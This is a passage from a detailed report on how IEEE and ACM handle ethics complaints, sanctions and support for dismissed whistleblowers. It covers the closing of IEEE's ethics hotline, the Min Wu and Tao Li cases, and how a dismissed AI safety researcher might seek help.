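Elden, who by then sat on that committee and helped to run the hotline, presented the case. The chair asked him to withdraw from the case, but Elden refused, and a heated argument followed. Elden took the request as a sign of hostility to engineers who needed help. He may have been right, but the chair also had a fair point, because Elden had handled Castro's inquiry on the hotline and would now be helping to judge it. Elden stayed, and the committee recommended support. The board authorised IEEE's lawyers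 to meet Castro's lawyers with the aim of filing an amicus brief on the principles involved.

By 2004 Castro's suit had been in the courts for nearly eight years. The company had tried and failed three times to have it dismissed. It had recently offered to settle, but Castro had refused because he wanted a precedent for every engineer in Pennsylvania. He had worked only sporadically since losing his job. Kumagai reported that IEEE had promised to file a brief if the case went to trial.

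That condition made the promise much weaker. A company that asks a court to dismiss a case early will often argue that the law does not recognise the employee's claim at all, and Castro wanted to establish that it did. A brief about engineers' duties might have been most useful at that stage, but IEEE was waiting for a trial.

Kumagai's article is the last detailed account of the lawsuit, and neither Unger nor Elden records how it ended. IEEE apparently never filed its brief, since Elden's memoir, which mentions events of 2015, still calls the BART brief IEEE's "first and only" one in a dismissal case. The campaigners also don't cite a Pennsylvania ruling in Castro's favour, and they surely would have if he had won one. He may have settled after all.

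In December 1999, the FDA forced Castro's former employer to recall the machine and correct the defect he had pointed out four years earlier.

### Closing the hotline

The hotline lasted about a year. In July 1997 the staff director of IEEE's insurance committee told Unger by e-mail that the committee thought the hotline was too risky and was recommending that IEEE close it. Unger protested and asked for a meeting, but got no answer. In August the executive committee accepted the recommendation and shut the hotline immediately, without hearing from the people who ran it.

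IEEE's lawyers were afraid of being sued. Unger checked how other organisations had fared. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, which had about as many members as IEEE, took more than 7,000 calls a year on its ethics hotline without a resulting lawsuit. The American Association of University Professors (AAUP) had advised professors on disputes at work for decades, also without a lawsuit. The American Civil Liberties Union answered tens of thousands of requests a year, and no caller had sued it. All three had reasonably priced insurance. IEEE staff had been arranging similar cover for the hotline until the executive committee told them to stop.

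Unger also argued that IEEE ran much larger risks in its other work without worrying about them. For example, it published technical standards, and a company might sue if a standard damaged its business. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers had paid $4.74 million in damages and legal costs after such a dispute. Insurance for standards work was so expensive that IEEE went without it.

On the evidence he gives, Unger has the better argument, but the lawyers' worry was reasonable. The hotline drew no lawsuits in its one year, but this is weak evidence because, at one or two contacts a week, it had handled perhaps 50 to 100. Some of what the volunteers told callers also came close to legal advice. An engineer who dropped a good claim because a volunteer thought it hopeless might have had a grievance against IEEE, and so might an employer whom a volunteer had criticised. Callers had never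 sued the civil liberties group, but that isn't evidence of what employers would do. The accountants' 7,000 calls a year are much better evidence that such risks were manageable.

The lawyers gave a different reason for stopping the support fund. The ethics committee had proposed a fund, paid for by voluntary contributions from members, to help engineers, including non-members, who were in trouble for defending the principles of the code. In 1996, just before the proposal reached the board, IEEE's lawyer warned that the fund might endanger IEEE's tax exemption. US tax law forbids a charity from letting its income enrich insiders, and the tax authorities might conceivably have decided that payments to engineers broke this rule. The lawyer did not think this very likely, but he advised IEEE to ask for a ruling in advance, which would take some months and cost $5,000 to $10,000.

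Unger thought the problem imaginary, because the AAUP had the same tax status as IEEE and had run such a fund for more than 40 years without trouble. But his committee agreed to wait for a ruling. IEEE officials then objected that asking for a ruling might prompt the tax authorities to examine IEEE's other activities and find unrelated violations. The lawyer shared this concern. When the committee asked him for a solution, he replied that he had no authority to do more work on the matter, and the fund never opened.

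In September 1997 the executive committee appointed a task force to review all this. The task force reported in February 1998 that the ethics committee had done an excellent job, and it recommended reopening the hotline immediately, perhaps with small changes to its guidelines. It had also prompted the insurance committee to get quotations, which put the cost of $1 million of cover at about $5,000 a year.

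According to Unger, the treasurer replied that the insurance committee considered these policies unsatisfactory, but did not explain why. Another officer doubted whether the ethics committee's bylaw allowed it to run a hotline, even though the same board had approved both. Only the president of IEEE-USA, the organisation's American arm, spoke in favour. IEEE's president then called a closed session with the lawyer and sent Unger out, although Unger chaired the committee whose work was under discussion. The executive committee voted to reject the task force's recommendations. When Unger asked for a copy of the report, he learned that it in effect did not exist because the executive committee had rejected it.

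A board is entitled to overrule a task force and to hear its lawyers in private, but suppressing the report is harder to defend. That kept members from comparing the task force's reasoning with that of the lawyers, and it left Unger's account of events as the only one.

### From a remark to a rule

IEEE then ended the regular ethics articles in its members' newspaper. Martha Sloan, a former IEEE president who chaired the Member Conduct Committee in 1998, proposed a service that would offer advice, mediation and panels of experts to engineers and employers in conflict. Her committee prepared the plan, but the board never approved it. Elden helped to set up a replacement for the hotline outside IEEE, at the Online Ethics Center, an academic project at Case Western Reserve University.

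IEEE also removed people who had pushed for these services. In December 1998 Elden learned that IEEE was replacing him on the Member Conduct Committee after three years of a five-year term. The timeline in IEEE Spectrum lists him among four supporters of the programmes whom the board removed, along with Unger, Ray Larsen and Victor Zourides. The campaigners attribute the removals to their views. They describe only Elden's case in any detail, and it involved friction as well as disagreement. The committee's chair had told the board that Elden's behaviour drove the previous chair to resign. Elden says the previous chair had told him he was resigning to spend more time on religious work.

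Also in 1998, Wally Read, IEEE's president in 1996, told the Member Conduct Committee that IEEE should stay out of ethical disputes between employers and employees. Elden and Sloan were on the committee then. The campaigners' accounts quote the remark in slightly different words, and none gives Read's reasons. Elden thinks the remark became policy. The order of events is consistent with that, but he has no document connecting the remark to the policy.

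IEEE merged the ethics and conduct committees into today's Ethics and Member Conduct Committee (EMCC) around 1999. Two restrictions then took hold. A bylaw bars the EMCC and its members from soliciting complaints or providing "advice to individuals". The second restriction began as an informal practice, which the board made official in 2005 by adding to the committee's operations manual that the EMCC "shall not be involved in employee-employer disputes".

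Elden discovered the second sentence ten years later. Because it came straight after a ban on collective bargaining, he wondered if it was meant only to keep the committee out of union business. He asked a senior IEEE staff member, who wrote back that it also covered professional and ethical disputes. A former chair told Elden that staff briefed the committee on the restriction as early as 2000, and that no dispute of this kind had come before it in his six years there. Staff screened requests before the committee saw them, so people may have asked for help without the committee knowing.

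The sentence is hard to reconcile with IEEE's bylaws, which still required members to send requests for support to this same committee, including those with allegations against employers. Elden argues that a bylaw outranks an operations manual, so the sentence was void. This is a reasonable reading, but even if IEEE had accepted it, a dismissed engineer would not have gained much, since support was at the board's discretion and the board could have turned down each request.

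### IEEE's reasons

Several times in 2017, the campaigners asked IEEE's executive director, its governance staff and the EMCC to explain the two restrictions, but nobody answered. The editors of IEEE's magazine and newspaper told them that neither publication had printed a justification since 1998. IEEE's case therefore has to be pieced together from the rules and what its opponents remember.

The only reasons on record, which Unger heard in 1997 and 1998, were lawsuits, insurance, tax status and the ethics committee's powers. They concern the hotline and the fund, and don't explain why the EMCC should stop considering cases like Castro's, which IEEE had handled under a formal procedure with its lawyers' help.

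IEEE's worry about looking like a union is a likelier explanation for that. Its constitution rules out collective bargaining, in which a union negotiates pay and conditions for a group of workers. *Recommendations to the IEEE Ad Hoc Committee on Ethics Programs* (Elden, Larsen and colleagues, 2017) reprints the support procedure in full. Under that procedure, the committee had to send an employer a letter disclaiming any intention to bargain on the engineer's behalf before contacting it. IEEE might well have decided that it was simpler to stay out of disputes at work. Even Charles Turner, a former EMCC chair who joined the campaign, warned his colleagues to keep well away from anything that bordered on union activity.

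The ban on giving advice also has a reasonable defence, though nobody at IEEE seems to have offered it. The EMCC investigates complaints against members. If a committee member has privately advised an engineer about a manager, and the engineer then files a complaint against that manager, the committee can hardly claim to be impartial. IEEE might have solved this by giving the two jobs to separate committees. In 2017 the campaigners proposed splitting the EMCC, but they wanted the half that heard complaints to give advice as well.

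Cost does not convincingly explain why IEEE ended its support. Unpaid volunteers ran the hotline, members' donations would have paid for the fund, and the insurance quote was trivial for an organisation of IEEE's size. A lawsuit like Castro's would have cost more, but an amicus brief is far cheaper than funding the case.

IEEE's international membership would have been a better argument, although Unger and Elden don't report anyone making it. Employment law differs between countries, so a volunteer in New Jersey could do little for an engineer in Germany or India. IEEE's policy allowed briefs in American courts, but elsewhere only in cooperation with a national society. An organisation that can properly help only some of its members has some reason to hesitate, although the hotline had coped by using volunteers from the callers' own regions.

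Elden's explanation is that members from management had taken control of IEEE and wanted to protect employers. He offers this as his opinion and relies mainly on the views of Read and his own former chair. A milder explanation would also fit the facts. Many of IEEE's members are or become managers, and its senior volunteers often come from large companies. Such people could have felt uneasy about judging another employer on the word of someone it had just fired, even if they weren't trying to protect anyone in particular.

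### The campaign of 2017

In December 2015 Elden, then 84, began writing to IEEE leaders in all ten regions to challenge the restrictions. He had no response until 2017, when IEEE's president, Karen Bartleson, referred the matter to a temporary board committee on ethics programmes under Greg Adamson. Elden assembled a group to advise the committee, which included Unger, Sloan, Turner, Larsen and Zourides.

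Adamson's committee had already proposed giving members training in the code, advice on ethical questions and help with "specific ethical challenges they face". It hoped to hire an outside company to provide the advice. Elden's group wanted the board to go further by deleting both restrictions and reviving the hotline. It also asked for an amendment to IEEE's constitution, which only a vote of the members could undo. The board had created the services of the 1990s and had been able to abolish them on its own.

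The campaign's own accounts conflict on whether it succeeded. ETHW's *IEEE's Concerned Ethics Volunteers CEV*, a page about the group, records that the board restored both advice and support in November 2017. But in the later of their two IEEE Spectrum posts, the campaigners write that IEEE stopped all ethics support in 1998 and that the "dark period" has continued for more than 20 years.

Both could be true if the board approved the change in November 2017 and IEEE then did little about it. The group names no engineer whom IEEE helped afterwards, and IEEE's *What to Know Before Submitting a Report* still rules out reports about members' employers. After Unger died in July 2023, Elden argued in *IEEE's Engineers and Technologists Need Their Own Professional Society* that business members had long dominated IEEE and that engineers needed a separate body. He probably did not think the 2017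 vote had given him what he wanted.

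## What IEEE's rules and sanctions cover now

IEEE kept its offer of support in its bylaws throughout these disputes. The 2022 version of Bylaw I-110.10 covers "engineers and scientists" whose livelihood is in danger wholly or partly because they followed the code. It lets them bring allegations against employers to the Ethics and Member Conduct Committee (EMCC). But in the FAQ for its reporting line, which many of them would probably find first, IEEE states that it does not accept any reports about employers.

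The FAQ advises members "seeking assistance regarding their employers" to find a lawyer, but the bylaw also offers assistance. The two texts can barely be reconciled, on the grounds that the line takes reports of misconduct while requests for support have their own procedure. A member who followed the FAQ's advice would still go to a lawyer without learning that she could also write to the committee.

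If the texts do conflict, the bylaw should prevail. IEEE (2017), in the introduction to its policies, ranks its constitution first, then its bylaws, then the policies, which must conform to both. Committees keep more detailed procedures in operations manuals. This ranking supports Elden's view that the EMCC's manual could not cancel the bylaw.

IEEE has since loosened the other restriction that Elden's group fought, the ban on advice. The ban once covered any "advice to individuals". In an early 2026 copy of IEEE's *Committee Vision and Mission*, it covers only advice "regarding complaints", and the committee may explain how to report misconduct. Under that wording, a committee member could tell an engineer what the code requires of her. The change may have come from the 2017 campaign or from later reforms. The same page still lists requests for support as part of the committee's work. It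 doesn't mention disputes with employers, either to keep that restriction or to lift it.

IEEE's 2026 web overview, *Member Conduct Committee*, describes a body that disciplines members and promotes ethics education. It attributes most ethical failures to ignorance of obligations or to "institutional pressures that engineers are not always prepared to resist". The remedy it describes is mainly training. It briefly refers to protections for people who uphold the code, but doesn't mention that IEEE may support someone who resisted the pressure and lost her job.

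### How IEEE disciplines a member

Anyone can file a misconduct complaint against an IEEE member, or against a non-member taking part in an IEEE activity. Under IEEE's bylaws, the complainant must file within five years of the act, or of discovering it if she could not reasonably have found out sooner. IEEE can discipline a member for a material violation of its code of ethics or other rules, or for other conduct that seriously harms IEEE.

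The Conduct Review Committee, a subcommittee of the EMCC, gathers information and makes findings. If the EMCC starts formal proceedings, IEEE's president appoints a hearing board with the directors' agreement. At the hearing, the accused member can give evidence and challenge the evidence against her, and the hearing board may consider only what it hears there. It needs a two-thirds vote to find against her. The board of directors then needs a two-thirds vote to uphold the finding and another to set the penalty. It may reduce a penalty the hearing board recommended, but not increase it.

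The bylaws provide for four formal sanctions. Censure is a letter of reprimand from the directors. Revocation takes away the grade of Senior Member or Fellow. Suspension temporarily removes all membership privileges. Expulsion ends membership, though the directors can later readmit the person by a two-thirds vote. The directors may announce a censure, suspension or expulsion to the membership and explain the circumstances, but they don't have to.

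IEEE revised this system in 2021 on the advice of a committee on diversity, inclusion and professional ethics. The committee had looked at reporting, mediation, adjudication, appeals and sanctions, according to *IEEE Revises Reporting Process for Professional Ethics Violations* (2021) in The Institute, IEEE's member newspaper. The new rules took effect on 1 April and gave people one central place to report misconduct.

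The only penalties in IEEE's 2010 bylaws were censure, suspension and expulsion. By 2022 IEEE had added revocation of a grade and a looser category of "disciplinary action", which it can also take against non-members.

In 2024 IEEE used that looser category against Min Wu, the president of its Signal Processing Society. After complaints from other members, it removed her from office and barred her from leadership positions until the end of 2027. Wu asked a New York court to annul the decision, but she lost in March 2025 and again on appeal that December. The appeal judgment, *In re Min Wu v. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers* (FindLaw), is one of the few public accounts of how the procedure works.

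The judges held that IEEE had followed its own rules. It had interviewed Wu, asked for her written answers and given her a way to appeal, and the directors had shortened her ban. It did not owe her a hearing, because removal from office is not among the sanctions that require one. IEEE can therefore remove a society president by a shorter procedure than it needs to censure an ordinary member.

### What the published cases were about

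IEEE found that Wu had broken the code of ethics with statements that harmed another member's reputation. The judges thought this conclusion "not irrational", which doesn't mean they would have reached it themselves. Wu disputed IEEE's reading of her statements, and the judgment doesn't quote them.

In November 2023, IEEE announced in IEEE Spectrum's *Notice to Membership* that its directors had suspended Peng Zhang, a Senior Member, for five years. A hearing board had found a violation of Section II, subsection 8 of the code. In IEEE's current code, this subsection forbids harassment, including sexual harassment and bullying. The notice doesn't describe what Zhang did or specify the kind of harassment. IEEE has published a few similar notices since 2020.

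Neither the Zhang notice nor the Wu judgment mentions a danger to the public or retaliation against someone who reported one. The code deals with public safety in Section I and retaliation in Section III, so the clause IEEE cited against Zhang covers neither.

IEEE's rule protecting reputation and employment, which goes back at least to its 1990 code, could in principle help a dismissed engineer. A manager who ended an engineer's career with a false accusation would have broken it. But the engineer could also face a complaint under it if she publicly and wrongly accused that manager of hiding a danger.

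Even a published sanction for retaliation would not necessarily mean that IEEE had protected a whistleblower at work. Under IEEE's separate Code of Conduct, members agree not to retaliate against anyone who reports misconduct or a violation of either code, so a sanction could be for a volunteer who punished a colleague for complaining about how a conference was run. IEEE also forbids retaliation against anyone, including non-members, who raises concerns about compliance with its rules, but it has little power to stop a company from firing them.

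IEEE's 2017 policies defined retaliation more narrowly, covering people who exercise their legal rights, take part in legal proceedings or report violations of the law to the proper authorities ("whistle-blowing"). A researcher who reports that a model failed a safety test may not be reporting a violation of any law.

Published cases are a poor guide to what IEEE receives, because the directors choose which ones to announce. IEEE does not tell the person who made a report what it decided or why. In 2017 Elden and colleagues asked for annual reports to members, with anonymised cases, because they thought the committee was not accountable to members. Without such reports, members cannot tell whether safety complaints are rare or IEEE turns them away.

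IEEE's instructions for filing reports suggest that it would reject many of them. It requires "a clear connection to IEEE policies, operations, or interests" and warns that membership alone does not give it jurisdiction. The bylaws, however, have no such limit and make any material violation of the code grounds for discipline.

Suppose a manager at an AI company who belongs to IEEE dismisses a researcher for reporting a danger that breaches the code. The manager has arguably broken the promise not to retaliate. But IEEE would probably decline a complaint, because the manager was acting on the company's business rather than IEEE's, unless it decided that the dismissal had materially affected its own reputation. IEEE seems to enforce the code mainly in its own affairs, even though members accept it as a guide to their whole working lives.

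IEEE also refuses to review "potential, hypothetical, or future issues". This is a reasonable rule for discipline, because nobody should lose their membership for something they haven't done. But it fits badly with the code's duty to disclose factors that "might" endanger the public, and much of the concern about AI models is about what they might do after release. IEEE asks people to allow seven to ten business days for it to review a report, and warns that it cannot deal with immediate safety issues.

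### A dismissed AI researcher asks for support

Suppose that an AI company dismisses a researcher after she reports a failed safety test, and that she asks IEEE for support, as the researchers dismissed by OpenAI in October 2026 could do. The detailed procedure is in Policy 7.11, which Elden and colleagues reprinted as it stood in 2017. The 2022 bylaw still refers to the policy by number. A request for support differs from a misconduct complaint in almost every respect:

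| | Misconduct complaint | Request for support |
|---|---|---|
| Who may bring it | Anyone | An engineer or scientist |
| Whom it may concern | A member, or a non-member in an IEEE activity | Anyone, including an employer |
| Time limit | Five years | Two years |
| How to submit it | By telephone or online | By traceable mail, as a notarised affidavit |
| Who considers it | The EMCC, and for formal sanctions a hearing board and the directors | The EMCC, then the directors |
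| What it can lead to | Discipline, up to expulsion | A published finding, a court brief or other help |

Her request could fail before anyone on the committee sees it. IEEE will refuse it if she submits it through the reporting line. If she writes to another IEEE office, IEEE may redirect her to that line, as it does with messages about reports. She has to know that the procedure exists and mail her request to the committee's chair.

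To make the request, she must swear to a typed statement before a notary, name the employer and anyone else likely to know about the matter, describe what happened and identify the clauses of the code that she followed. She must also supply supporting evidence, which is difficult for an AI researcher whose test results are confidential. The policy partly addresses this by allowing her to tell IEEE that other relevant documents exist, and where they are, without handing them over. The committee promises confidentiality only "to the extent practicable".

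The chair then checks the date and, if the incident happened more than two years earlier, returns everything without copying it. Someone dismissed in October 2026 would have until October 2028 to file, if IEEE counted from the dismissal. But IEEE might count from the original argument about safety, which could have begun much earlier. In that case, a researcher who spent two years trying to resolve the problem inside the company, as the codes encourage, could miss the deadline.

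The EMCC's manual could end the matter at this stage. If it still bars the committee from disputes between employees and employers, and staff still take that to include ethical disputes, they would presumably return her request or not answer it. She could cite the bylaw in reply, but she would be arguing with the organisation that wrote both rules.

The bylaw also says that a request for support may not ask the EMCC to support "a member who is the subject of a complaint". This is probably meant to stop accused members from asking the committee to side with them against their accusers. Read literally, though, it would let a hostile manager block a member's request by filing a complaint against her. IEEE would probably reject a complaint about what she did at work, for the same reason that it would reject her complaint about the manager. It might accept a complaint that she had criticised the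 manager at an IEEE conference.

If the request gets past all this, the committee has 120 days to investigate, and IEEE's president can allow more. Before contacting the company, the committee must get a waiver from the employee and send the disclaimer about collective bargaining. The company doesn't have to respond. IEEE could then ask, as it did for Virginia Edgerton, whether the employer had properly answered the warning. That question would fit the bylaw, which limits IEEE's help to "issues of ethical principle". But a committee with no access to the model or the test records might decide it didn't know enough to answer even that question.

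The committee can reject the request as having no merit. It must then send her its report, and it may reconsider if she produces important new information within ten business days. Under the policy, the committee sends the directors only the requests it thinks have merit, but under the bylaw it reports to them on "any requests" it has investigated. The bylaw ranks higher, so she could argue that the directors should see her case even if the committee rejects it.

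The directors make the final decision. They may appoint an advisory board, publish findings in her support and take "such further action" as serves her, IEEE or the profession. That phrase is broad enough to include money. But the directors can accept all of the committee's findings and take no action.

They could also authorise an amicus brief if she sued. According to an older page, IEEE's *Ethics and Ethical Support*, the executive committee can file one on a matter of ethical principle. The reporting line's rules might again be an obstacle, since IEEE may stop reviewing a report once related legal proceedings begin. If it treated requests for support the same way, it could stop considering hers once she sued.

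A researcher who had never joined IEEE could make the same request because the 2022 bylaw is not limited to members, although the older page mentions assistance only for members. The directors might be less willing to spend money and risk goodwill for someone who had never paid dues or agreed to the code. She could still meet the bylaw's requirement by showing that she had acted on the code's principles.

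If IEEE refused to consider her request at all, membership would help her more. In the Wu case, as reported by FindLaw, the judges treated IEEE's bylaws as a contract with its members and asked whether IEEE had followed its own procedures. If IEEE returned a member's request unread, she could argue that it had broken that contract, because the bylaw requires the committee to report to the directors on the requests it investigates. Even if she won, a court would probably only order IEEE to consider the request. A non-member would have no such contract.

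## ACM's complaints, sanctions and conferences

ACM has no equivalent of IEEE's support bylaw. Its enforcement procedure does not provide for payments, court briefs or inquiries into dismissals. A dismissed researcher can use it only to file a complaint against the manager who fired her, if that manager belongs to ACM.

A committee of ACM volunteers wrote in *After the Complaint*, a 2023 article in the society's magazine, Communications of the ACM, that ACM "cannot redress harm against individuals, but only violations of ACM policies". The committee added that individuals are free to seek a private resolution of their disputes.

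The closest ACM comes to personal help is an advice column called Ask an Ethicist. Its Committee on Professional Ethics answers some readers' questions on its website. An engineer might learn there what the code requires, but a public column is a poor place to describe an employer's failed safety test. ACM's special interest group on human–computer interaction, SIGCHI, also runs a support service for people who have experienced or witnessed violations of ACM policies, most of which concern behaviour at ACM's own events and in its publications.

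### How a complaint proceeds

Under the 2022 version of ACM's procedure, the complainant fills in a form, identifies the clause of the code allegedly violated and describes the facts. She normally has 180 days from the alleged violation to file, whereas IEEE allows five years. The chair of the ethics committee then decides whether to take up the complaint and has sole discretion to reject it. The chair can also start a case without a complainant.

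The accused person must be a member of ACM or of one of its special interest groups. In mid-2024, the committee was still examining whether to apply the code to non-members, according to Marty Wolf's *Annual Report of the Committee on Professional Ethics*. Wolf chaired the committee and led the group that wrote *After the Complaint*.

If the chair takes up a complaint, ACM's chief executive can appoint staff or committee members to interview both sides and collect documents. ACM aims to finish this within six months. The chair decides whether the accused broke the code and recommends a penalty, which can be counselling, community service, a reprimand, a ban or expulsion. ACM can offer the accused a settlement at any stage, and it keeps most settlements confidential.

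An accused member who rejected the penalty could have a hearing before ACM's governing Council, or before three randomly chosen Council members if ACM offered that and the accused agreed. The Council had to decide whether the violation more likely than not happened, and whether it showed a lack of integrity or gave some other reasonable cause for action. Three-quarters of all Council members had to vote for a punishment, so an absence had the same effect as a vote against it. The chief executive's side and the accused could call witnesses, but the complainant could not.

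According to Wolf, ACM finished updating this policy in March 2024. One change is that appeals, which used to go to ACM's president, now go to an Appeals Committee, whose decision is final. A person has 30 days to appeal and must offer new material or other substantive information that might change the result. The ACM page on appeals mentions a "decision subcommittee" of the ethics committee, which suggests that the full Council no longer hears ordinary cases.

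The page gives a right of appeal only to people whom ACM has sanctioned, so a dismissed engineer could not appeal if ACM rejected her complaint. In disputes over publications, however, both sides can appeal under rules that ACM updated in April 2025.

### A complaint about a dismissal

A researcher fired for raising a safety concern could best argue that her manager broke the ban on retaliation. Under the 2022 text, it is inconsistent with the code to threaten or retaliate against people who report suspected violations of the code in good faith. Suppose she was fired for telling her manager that releasing a model would break the code's clause on risky systems. The ban seems to cover her, because it doesn't require the report to have been made to ACM. But the only remedy in that part of the policy is for members who suffer retaliation for complaining to ACM. They may file a further complaint,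 which ACM handles like the first one.

Her complaint might not get that far. Under the 2022 text, the chair and the chief executive may decline a complaint about a dispute in which another organisation has "a more substantial interest". An employer could claim such an interest in almost any dismissal. They may also decline or postpone a complaint that is the subject of a lawsuit or a government investigation, so going to court could delay or end her ACM complaint. According to Communications of the ACM, ACM also dismisses complaints that appear to use the process to settle a disagreement between people, and a company would probably describe hers that way.

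These rules allow ACM to refuse her complaint but do not require it to. On paper, ACM has more freedom than IEEE to examine what members do at work, because it expects them to follow the code "in all of their professional activities". The magazine article's example of a code violation is a conflict of interest at an event that ACM does not run.

A complaint would also restrict what she can disclose and keep. Under the 2022 policy, everyone involved, including the complainant, is expected to keep the proceedings confidential, and a breach may itself violate the code. She may talk to a lawyer at her own expense, and to her immediate family if they promise secrecy. When the case ends, the chief executive tells participants to delete their documents about it. Someone suing her former employer usually has to preserve relevant documents, and under the policy, people with competing legal obligations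 should discuss them with the chief executive.

Virginia Edgerton got little from IEEE beyond published findings. A complainant who wins at ACM cannot count on even having the findings published. ACM may announce the result to its members, but a complainant who announces it herself risks a complaint against her.

### What ACM has punished

ACM runs three separate systems, for the code, for harassment at its events and for its publications. *After the Complaint* gave estimates for a typical year:

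| Policy | Complaints a year | Fit to investigate | The article's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code of ethics | 5–10 | 2–5 | Conflict of interest at a non-ACM venue |
| Harassment | 10–15 | 5–10 | Intimidating someone |
| Publications | About 100 | About 35 | Misconduct by a peer reviewer |

The figures are rough. A table in the same article lists 5 to 10 code investigations a year and 20 to 30 publication investigations. Even so, complaints under the code are rare. ACM had about 100,000 members and received perhaps one complaint a year for every 10,000 to 20,000 of them. Engineers may see no point in complaining to ACM about events at work, or may not know that they can. The totals don't separate safety complaints from the rest.

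ACM publishes much better figures for misconduct in publishing. ACM's *Ethics and Plagiarism Update* counts 376 new complaints in the financial years 2017 to 2025. ACM dismissed 95 as out of scope or lacking evidence, and 98 were still open. It decided the other 183 and found a violation in 115 of them, or 63 per cent. The busiest year was 2025, with 82 complaints, so the magazine's estimate of about 100 a year looks too high unless it included complaints that the later table leaves out.

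Of those 82 complaints, 62 were about authorship, mostly who wrote what and who copied whom, and 14 were about peer review. Three alleged falsified research or other research misconduct, and two were in a category that covers coercion, abuse, harassment and retaliation. These complaints were about publications, not about employers dismissing engineers in retaliation, and ACM's policy prevents it from investigating claims about work published elsewhere.

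The penalties can be severe. ACM barred the organiser of several conferences from all its venues for 25 years for manipulating papers' reference lists to cite the organiser's own work. The scheme affected more than 100 papers. ACM also barred a professor for a year for failing to supervise students who used generative AI to produce a list of citations and did not check it. For the worst violations, ACM's *Penalties for Publication Violations* prescribes a five-year ban, a referral to the ethics committee and a notice to the offender's employer.

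A notice to the employer is a serious threat to a professor whose university cares about plagiarism. But it would matter little to a manager at an AI company who had fired a researcher on the company's instructions, because the company would already approve of the firing.

### The expulsion of Tao Li

The best-documented case under the code involves Tao Li, a professor of computer engineering at the University of Florida. ACM's Council voted unanimously on 11 June 2021 to expel him, and ACM banned him from publishing with it until 2036. *Upholding ACM's Principles*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that investigators found Li had interfered with peer review at three or more conferences. In one case he gave reviewers' names and scores to his graduate student, Huixiang Chen, and had Chen draft favourable comments, which two reviewers then posted as their own.

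Chen had also told Li that the paper contained incorrect or falsified results, and Li coerced him into publishing it anyway. Of ACM's published cases, this is the closest to the situation of a safety researcher in a company, because a junior person raised a technical concern and someone with power over his career overrode it. ACM took the coercion seriously, but Chen had died in 2019, before the investigation began, and the penalty affected Li's professional standing.

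The case also gives some idea of what a proper inquiry requires. ACM and IEEE set up a joint committee in early 2020 and hired professional investigators, who obtained dozens of messages. Li obstructed them with what ACM called obvious false theories and spurious procedural arguments. Yet the evidence concerned conferences that the two societies sponsored, whereas an AI company could decline to show ACM its messages. According to Communications of the ACM, ACM spent more than $125,000 on legal and investigative fees in the second half of 2022, across all cases under all its policies.

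None of these cases involved a member who endangered the public, or a manager who punished an employee for reporting a danger. ACM keeps most of its decisions secret, so it may have dealt with such a case privately. But the cases it has chosen to describe are about research, publishing and behaviour at conferences, where ACM controls something the offender wants.

ACM enforces its bans through a database. Before appointing someone to a conference committee, the chair searches it for the person's name. According to SIGCHI, if a current ban applies, the chair learns that the person is ineligible but not why or for how long. In nearly a year, users made close to 400,000 queries without finding anyone who had accepted a role they were barred from. ACM took this as good evidence that offenders comply voluntarily. The result may also reflect how few people are under sanction, and SIGCHI expected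 banned people to turn down invitations once they knew about the check.

Such a ban would hurt some AI researchers more than others. ACM runs well-regarded conferences on data mining and on the social effects of algorithms. But it doesn't run NeurIPS, one of the leading machine-learning conferences, which the minutes of ACM's *SIG Governing Board Meeting* (2024) refer to as a separate organisation. At ACM's *SIG Governing Board Meeting* (2023), leaders of the group on embedded systems reported that its researchers were sending many papers to top AI conferences instead, because they considered these more prestigious. A manager at an AI lab who was banned from every ACM event could still publish at leading AI conferences such as NeurIPS.

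### The proposal to disclose more

After the Li case, ACM faced pressure to say more about its decisions. It had named Li, but the investigation had also uncovered a ring of researchers who colluded in peer review, and ACM sanctioned the others without naming them. Its computer architecture group, SIGARCH, asked for guidance on whether people under investigation for severe misconduct could stay active in the community. In the summer of 2021, ACM set up Wolf's committee to recommend a disclosure policy.

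In March 2023, ACM released the committee's second draft for comment. Under this draft, ACM would not have published offenders' names. For minor violations, it would have told almost nobody beyond the people involved. For serious ones, it could have told the offender's employer. If a community's members already knew of the harm, ACM would also have given the community's leaders the offender's name, the finding and the penalty. ACM would also have published yearly totals, including how many complaints it dismissed and upheld, with a short anonymous description of each serious violation.

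ACM asked a law firm to review the draft. The lawyers thought that "the risk of a defamation claim is significant" and that ACM had no duty to name known harassers. They warned that even an anonymous account could lead to a lawsuit if people who knew the circumstances could identify the offender. They also thought ACM's existing rules already let it disclose enough in cases of serious harm.

The committee had similar worries about confidential disclosures. In *ACM's Section 2.3 Complaints under investigation*, an online discussion of the draft, it wrote that telling even one person meant preparing for the same consequences as telling the public. One commenter was concerned that people might keep harming others during a long investigation. The committee shared this concern and replied that decision makers could depart from the policy if the facts of a case required it.

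Members were still unhappy in November 2023, when someone from the theory group told a meeting of special interest group leaders about three young researchers who had complained about an ACM Fellow. The ethics committee dealt with the complaint, but the researchers were not allowed to share the outcome. "What kind of process is that?" the speaker asked. Yannis Ioannidis, then ACM's president, replied that names had to stay confidential for ethical and legal reasons, and that the new policy would provide statistics and anonymous examples, according to ACM's minutes.

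ACM seems to have adopted some version of the policy soon afterwards. Wolf lists the consultation as finished in March 2024, and by April the menu on ACM's home page included a "Policy on Complaint Process Disclosure", which was the draft's title. The statistics and examples that ACM now publishes on plagiarism and peer review are much like those the draft called for. Wolf's report for the year to June 2024 is less informative about the code, as it mentions dozens of meetings about complaints but gives no totals for complaints or penalties.

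If ACM published the same table for its ethics code as it does for plagiarism, with a line for workplace retaliation, an engineer deciding whether to complain could see whether ACM had ever upheld a retaliation complaint. The legal objection is weak here, because a yearly total would not identify anyone.

The same report lists ethics committee projects that cost $22,815 in all, covering explanatory documents about the code, work with an international federation of computing societies, and studies of how the code might apply to non-members and to AI. As far as Wolf knew, only four of the committee's 21 members came from industry. A committee made up mostly of academics is well suited to judging plagiarism, but it would need outside help to judge whether a company had good technical reasons for overruling a safety researcher.

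### Whether reading the code changes decisions

A code could still protect the public without much enforcement if it changed what people did. In *Using the New ACM Code of Ethics in Decision Making*, Anderson, Johnson and colleagues explain that professional associations have traditionally relied on deterrence. These associations wanted to convince the public that they could regulate themselves, and they saw a code backed by a review board as the way to do so. ACM investigates so few complaints under its code that the threat of sanctions can't have much effect on software developers in companies. To change what those developers do, the text of the code would have to persuade them.

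In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018), Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers 11 short scenarios, each of which posed an ethical choice. They told some participants to consider the ACM code when deciding, and compared their answers with a control group's. The instruction had no observed effect on the answers.

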